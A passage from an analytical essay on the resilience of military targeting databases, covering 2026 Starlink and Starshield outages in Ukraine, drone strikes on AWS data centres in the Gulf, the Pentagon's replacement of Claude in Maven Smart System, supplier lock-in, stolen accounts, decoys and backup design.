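In the later outage, Brovdi reported the failure at 07:28 and the first recovery at 08:02, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*. The February 2026 problems came from a scheme to stop Russian forces from using Starlink. Topky's *Putinova armáda čelí katastrofe* reports that some Ukrainian units had short outages because of technical errors when entering codes. Soldiers who hadn't registered their private terminals also had problems, according to Dagens' *Starlink Blackout Throws Russian Units Into Chaos Across the Front*.

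The limits in October and November 2026 affected moving equipment, so a headquarters with a fixed terminal could presumably still read the database, but it received less new information. In October, a Ukrainian corps lost connections for 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of only 110 to 120 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). At those speeds, a drone travels about 300 to 670 metres before its position updates again. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that links worked again, even above 400 km/h, according to Mediafax's *Zelenski acuză noi restricții americane asupra Starshield* (2026).

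In November a Ukrainian official said that speed limits on Starshield affected 10 per cent of missions on the first day and 50 per cent on the second, and that all missions failed on the third (Ravid, *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, 2026). He presumably meant missions that needed speeds above the limit. President Zelensky said some Russian drones had got through because interceptors couldn't fly fast enough (Meduza, *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front*, 2026). SpaceX said nothing had changed (Altman, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026), but a Ukrainian diplomat said the company had told Kyiv of a technical problem (UNN, *Restrictions on Starshield’s operation in Ukraine*). The cause was still in dispute on 2 December (Vivdych, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*, 2026).

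Russian units had the longest reported loss of ordinary communications. After the February cut-off they relied mainly on traditional means for several days, then received terminals for Russian satellites and made more use of mesh networks, in which drones and ground stations relay one another's signals (OSW (2026)). tportal's *Paralizirano rusko zapovjedništvo* reports that some units returned to paper maps and to couriers with memory cards. It also carries a claim by Atesh, a Ukrainian partisan group, that Russian units unaware of one another's positions destroyed their own 12-man assault group. An outdated map could cause such an accident, but no independent source has confirmed the claim, and Atesh has an interest in making the Russians look helpless.

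### Local copies, visible ages, radio and practice

Reading a local copy is faster than asking a distant server, but the copy becomes less consistent with the others with every minute offline. Local copies suit a no-strike list because the list is small. If each of 50,000 entries takes 200 bytes, the whole list is 10 megabytes. A slow military radio that carries 2,400 bits a second would need more than nine hours to send it, but only about 13 seconds to send 20 changes. Ground staff should therefore keep the full list loaded on every aircraft that is ready to fly, so that crews need to receive only changes in the air. The early take-off and the failed e-mail at Kunduz would then have mattered less.

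Showing the time of the last synchronisation takes little effort and barely slows anybody down. The corps officer at 10:05 would see "valid target, last synchronised 09:58" and could call Central Command before acting. The software has to check that the link is working as well as track changes, because a screen with no new entries looks the same whether the area is quiet or the link is down. The main server could send a short signal every ten seconds, and the display could show a warning after three missed signals. The synchronisation time doesn't show which record has changed, and staff in a hurry may ignore it, as commanders reportedly did with age warnings before the first strikes on Iran.

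Voice radio can carry the few changes that matter most, but it is slow. If reading out a record and having the listener repeat it takes 30 seconds, 20 changes take ten minutes. People also mishear numbers, and wrong information can spread by voice, as it did on the USS Vincennes. Radio works better for a single question, such as when a crew reads out its aim point and asks a connected headquarters to compare it with the no-strike list, which might take a minute. Judging by Kunduz, this check is of little use unless one named person at the other end is responsible for it and the crew may not fire without an answer. In a jammed area, the crew may never get an answer. Polskie Radio reports that Brovdi called for more varied communications after the July 2025 outage. A second satellite provider or a ground link would help, provided it doesn't depend on the same equipment.

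Practising without the network takes training time and slows exercises, but it may be the only way to find out whether the other measures work. The US Army's testers already plan trials with weak and interrupted connections. A useful trial would cut off a corps for two hours without notice while other headquarters change 20 records, protect three of the corps' planned targets and assign weapons to three more. The examiners would count how many protected places the corps tried to strike, how many weapon assignments it duplicated, and how many valid attacks it abandoned while waiting for confirmation. They would also need to continue checking after the link returned, because a bad rule for merging the copies could erase the three protections at every headquarters.

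## Failures that reach every user: data centres, suppliers and intruders

When one headquarters loses its connection, the rest of the force can carry on and may be able to help it by radio. If the failure is in the data centre that stores the database, in a supplier's software or in the system that checks passwords, every headquarters is affected at once. A component whose loss disables or corrupts everything that depends on it is called a single point of failure. The usual protection is a backup, which is of little use if the same event can destroy both the component and its backup.

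### Why a third backup may add little

Suppose two backup servers each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 months (0.01 × 0.01). If every fault that stops one also stops the other, perhaps because they share a power supply, they fail together once in 100 months. Engineers call the second case common-cause failure.

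Most systems fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the chance that one backup fails and β is the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all of them, the chance that *n* backups fail together is roughly

$$\beta p+\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^n$$

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two backups fail together | Three backups fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
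| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of server failures have a shared cause, adding a third server to the existing two barely helps. Moving one of the two to a different power supply could help much more, if it cut shared-cause failures to 1 per cent of the total.

Shared software can also make machines fail together, even when they are far apart. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a large outage in Virginia in October 2025. A program there kept the network addresses of a database service up to date. According to AWS, it ran "redundantly and fully independently" in three locations. But all three copies wrote to the same address list. One copy, running late, replaced the list with an old version just as another was deleting old versions, which left the service with no address.

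The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance, but an enemy chooses what to attack and can strike two buildings if he knows that the database can survive the loss of one.

### What happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones". According to *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), the zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another, and very fast links connect them. This separation protects against a fire or a local power cut, but a drone that can reach one zone can probably reach the others.

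On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, objects hit a data centre in one of the three zones of AWS's United Arab Emirates region and started a fire, according to AWS's event log (2026). The fire department shut off the power. Amazon's main storage service kept working normally because it was built to survive the loss of one zone. About 17 hours later, AWS began investigating problems that turned out to be a power failure in a second zone. Many requests to the storage service then failed. Servers already running in the third zone kept going, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

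AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the loss of the two Emirati zones as simultaneous, but the times in AWS's log are 17 hours apart. Two zones that back each other up will both be down if the second fails before the first is repaired. Suppose each zone breaks down on average once in 1,000 days, independently of the others. If repairs take six hours, the chance that a particular second zone fails in that time is 0.025 per cent. If they take six months, it is about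 16 per cent. War damage weakens a backup scheme both by making failures more likely and by making repairs much slower.

AWS estimated on 1 March that repairs would take hours, and on 2 March that they would take at least a day. By 30 April the company expected them to take several months and had suspended billing in both countries, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On 15 September it said it could not restore data held only in the first Emirati zone.

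AWS's Bahrain region lost more. Amazon said on 23 March that drone activity had disrupted it (Bensinger's *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity* (2026)). The loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline, and AWS has since said it can't recover any data stored only there (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026)).

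### Who kept working and who didn't

The harm to customers depended largely on how they had arranged their backups. Those already running in several zones noticed nothing when the first zone failed. Many others had planned to start replacement servers only when they needed them, and AWS warned of delays because demand had risen in the zones that still worked. A plan that relies on spare capacity can therefore fail when many customers need that capacity at once.

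The loss of the second zone also disrupted the control panel and command-line tools that customers use to manage their data. AWS was advising customers to move everything out of the region while some of the tools they needed to do so were not working.

Christian describes bank, hospital and government customers that had to wait for the local sites to recover because national rules required them to keep their data inside the country. A secret military database has a similar problem, since only specially approved sites may hold it. Ukraine, by contrast, moved Delta's servers abroad around the start of the full-scale invasion.

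Failures also spread to companies that rent from Amazon and to their customers. Tom's Hardware found that three large Emirati banks, two payment firms and the delivery service Careem reported disruption. MongoDB, a database supplier that uses AWS, marked its incident notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) "Resolved" on 3 September, although according to its text the problem continued. The company had changed the label to make its status page easier to use, but a headquarters that read only the label would have thought the service was back.

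### Were military systems there?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there, and AWS declined to comment. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the American military runs some of its computing, including Claude, on AWS, but this doesn't show that any of it runs in the Gulf.

Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs a technology company, made the most specific statement, telling DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government operations in the United States but that the damaged sites might have held contractors' data or other non-operational data. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to DefenseScoop. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites served the American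 or Israeli military, and interprets the attacks mostly as a message to supporters of American military power.

There is no public evidence that the strikes affected MSS or any other targeting database, but they show that drones can disrupt a commercial cloud. A host government can have a lot at stake in such a cloud. DefenseScoop reports that AWS publications suggest Bahrain had moved about 85 per cent of its government data to the local AWS region. An armed force that keeps its own database in several buildings close together would face the same danger from drones.

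### One language model, and then none

MSS depended on a single company for its language model. CSIS reports that Palantir brought Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks in November 2024. Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but MSS users could not, because few models were approved to run on secret networks.

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were renegotiating a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, arguing that defence software must come without supplier restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing the company's products, and the war with Iran began the next day.

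It is unclear how quickly MSS switched models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said on 10 September that all MSS work had moved "months ago", along with about 90 per cent of the department's classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other people told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

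The BBC's sources also said that Claude had been embedded in MSS, but the report doesn't establish that it was still there in the last few weeks. Both accounts could be true if MSS switched early and other systems took longer. Either way, the Pentagon missed its August deadline by more than a month. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

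The legal position is unsettled too. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court ruled against the exclusion in August, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September. The Korean news site iNews24 describes the second ruling more narrowly, as a refusal to suspend the Pentagon's decision.

MSS would have kept running without the language model, because its map, records and image detectors don't depend on one. Officers could still have searched for launchers with filters. But the work would have been slower, and the BBC's sources called Claude a critical tool for sorting large amounts of information.

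Dependence can also come from habit. One official told Vincent that he turns away staff who bring him work they haven't run through AI at least once. He was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, but if targeting staff work under similar rules, they may get out of practice at searching without AI.

### Do three models make a backup?

Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. MSS users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael has been on one side of the dispute, and he offered no test results. A model's speed also doesn't indicate how often its summaries leave out a source or count one lorry twice.

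Using several models protects users only if one can replace another. Suppose three companies each supply one model, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of withdrawing in a year. If each model does a different job, the chance of losing at least one is almost 3 per cent, so the system is more fragile than if it relied on a single model. If any model can do every job, users lose the service only when all three companies withdraw, which would happen about once in a million years if the withdrawals were independent.

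They may not be independent, because every model reaches MSS users through Palantir's software, and a disagreement about what the military may do with AI could involve several companies at once. CSIS lists SpaceX among the AI companies with Pentagon agreements, so a force that used both a SpaceX model and Starlink could lose both in one dispute.

Staff could check in advance whether one model can replace another by giving both the same few hundred questions with known answers. They would have to repeat the test after each update.

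### Dependence on Palantir

Replacing the language model took months, and replacing the platform beneath it would probably take much longer. At the conference Defense One covered, Cameron Stanley said MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Those systems were awkward to use together, but when one failed, the others kept running. If the military has retired them, staff can't go back to them when MSS stops working.

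In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a "program of record", giving it its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* quotes a former senior defence official as saying that if Palantir makes MSS the main command platform, this would "lock them in for a decade". The Pentagon had already raised the limit on the MSS contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

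The same official supported the change overall, and there are good reasons for it. Emelia Probasco, who studied the Scarlet Dragon exercises, told DefenseScoop that program status shows the armed services that they should organise training and maintenance. She also worried that the new status might stifle the innovation that had made MSS popular.

The Pentagon could keep Palantir but depend on it less, for example through a contract that requires a regular export of every record, with its sources and dates, in a format other software can read. It would then have to load the export into another system from time to time, because missing links between records may go unnoticed until somebody tries to use them.

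### When the supplier leaves

Suppliers can also cut off customers, unlike in the American case, where the customer ordered the supplier out. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records and found support for parts of the reporting. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

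*The Guardian* also reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, before the cut-off. If so, moving stored files was far easier than removing Claude from American systems. Recordings stay the same when they are moved to another company's disks, whereas replacing the model behind a search assistant may change its answers. The article also helped by giving the unit several weeks' warning.

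Whatever commanders think of the companies' reasons in these cases, they have to plan for a supplier withdrawing its service. A supplier's limits may prevent abuses, and removing them to make the service more dependable would also remove that protection. A government can instead agree with the supplier, before a war, on which uses are forbidden, how much notice either side must give, and what happens to the data during the notice period. It can then avoid making an essential step depend on a service it knows the supplier may withdraw.

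### What one stolen account can do

An intruder can do more damage than a power cut, because users keep trusting a database that still appears to work. Operators of a large system should expect some accounts to be stolen. If each of 100,000 users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving away a password in a year, ten accounts will be stolen on average, and a year with none would be extremely unlikely. The harm depends mostly on what each stolen account can open and change.

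In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, then the US Army's chief technology officer, criticised an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, the army's new command network. A team led by the defence company Anduril was building it, with Palantir and Microsoft among the partners. Breaking Defense and Reuters reported the memo that October. Chiulli wrote that the army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. He concluded that the army should treat the system as very high risk.

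The army replied that it had since dealt with the most serious problems. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer, described the memo as part of the process for finding and fixing weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Prototypes normally have faults, and the memo shows that somebody inside the army was looking for them. But the replies came from those responsible for the system, and outsiders cannot check the repairs. The memo was about this prototype, not MSS.

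The missing logs of user activity were particularly serious. Suppose an intruder using a stolen account changes 40 of 100,000 records over a month. If the system logs every change, staff can find the account's 40 edits and reverse them. Without a log, any record could be false, and checking them all at two hours each would take 125 analysts a year.

Replication doesn't protect against tampering, because it copies false changes to every site along with true ones. A backup against tampering has to preserve older versions that ordinary accounts can't alter. Delta keeps old data, which could help if a stolen account can't rewrite that data too.

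Attackers have also targeted Delta's users. In December 2022 CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, warned of messages telling users to update their security certificates. The messages came from a defence ministry employee's compromised e-mail account, among other channels. Their attachments led to malicious software that could steal files and browser data. The warning does not show that the attackers got into Delta.

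The sender's address looked genuine, so "only open messages from people you know" would have been poor advice. Limiting each soldier to the map layers that his task requires, as Ukraine does, works even after someone falls for such a message, though it may hide something useful just outside his area. Reading and editing should also be separate permissions, so that an intruder with read-only access can learn what the army knows but cannot mark a depot as closed or move a friendly unit on the map.

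### False reports and decoys

An enemy can get false data into a shared database without breaking in, by planting an invented report for people to pass on or setting out a decoy that looks like a weapon on camera. Armies did both long before computers, but a shared database leads more people to believe the same falsehood and makes its source harder for them to trace.

Suppose ten headquarters assess the same decoy separately, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being fooled. On average, three of them will believe it. If one analyst with the same 30 per cent chance of error judges it for all ten, the average is still three, but either all ten are fooled or none are.

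| Arrangement | Nobody fooled | Some fooled, others not | All ten fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate judgements | 3% | 97% | About 1 in 170,000 |
| One shared judgement | 70% | Never | 30% |

Sharing has an advantage here, because an analyst who spots the decoy protects every user. But if he is wrong, no one else has made a separate judgement that could contradict his. When each headquarters keeps its own database, their assessments will almost certainly differ, which gives them a reason to look again.

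Double counting also helps the enemy, who needs to deceive only the first observer if later users take copies of the report for confirmation. The best protection is to look for evidence that the enemy would have had to fake separately. A photograph and a record of fuel deliveries to the site are stronger support than two photographs from the same angle. Staff can also keep reports from unproven sources in a separate layer, where analysts can search them but software can't use them to change a target's status, though this will delay some true reports. Once staff discover a deception, they have to trace its copies, as with any other error.

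### Would scattered servers be safer?

Defenders of large clouds would object that the Gulf attacks don't justify going back to a server in each headquarters. Small sites have fewer guards, fewer engineers and often no second copy of their data. In the Emirates, Amazon's storage survived the complete loss of one zone, while data kept in a single server room would have been destroyed. Most customers also recovered. In Bahrain, most had moved to other regions before the second zone failed, according to Amazon's final update, copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. Chan found that the disruption stayed mostly local, unlike earlier AWS software failures that spread around the world.

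Ordinary cloud failures also tend to be short. Sentivel counted nine AWS incidents in 90 days, with an average repair time of 1.8 hours. That average can't include the Gulf outages, which were still open after months, so it doesn't show how quickly AWS can recover in a war.

Suppose an army keeps a tenth of its data on each of ten scattered servers, without backups, and each server has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year. On average, the army loses 5 per cent of its data a year. If it instead keeps all its data in a large cloud with a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything in a year, the average loss is only 0.5 per cent. But when the cloud does fail, the army loses all its data, whereas it would almost never lose all ten scattered servers in one year. The average is a reasonable guide for a company that can insure itself, but an army also has to consider whether it could still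 fight after the worst loss.

Scattering servers doesn't always prevent failures with a common cause either. If ten servers run the same unpatched software, one intruder can break into all of them, and a small headquarters may be slower to install the patch. But small servers are easier to hide and move than data centres, which Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame described to Chan as massive. The guards and fences around data centres are meant to stop intruders and don't protect against missiles.

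On this evidence, an armed force would do best to use a large cloud for daily work and keep a much smaller independent copy. At 20 kilobytes each, 100,000 written records fill 2 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, whereas the imagery behind them may need a data centre. The copy should be far away and run on different software, and a different team should hold the keys. However, every extra copy of a secret file is another one to steal, and an old copy can bring back errors that analysts have since corrected. Limiting the copy to a short list of essential records, updated daily and marked with its date, keeps both risks small.

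Staff also have to practise restoring from the backup with the main site switched off. In the Emirates, customers whose data was intact found that the management tools had failed along with the zones. A military backup might likewise depend on a password server in the building that was hit.
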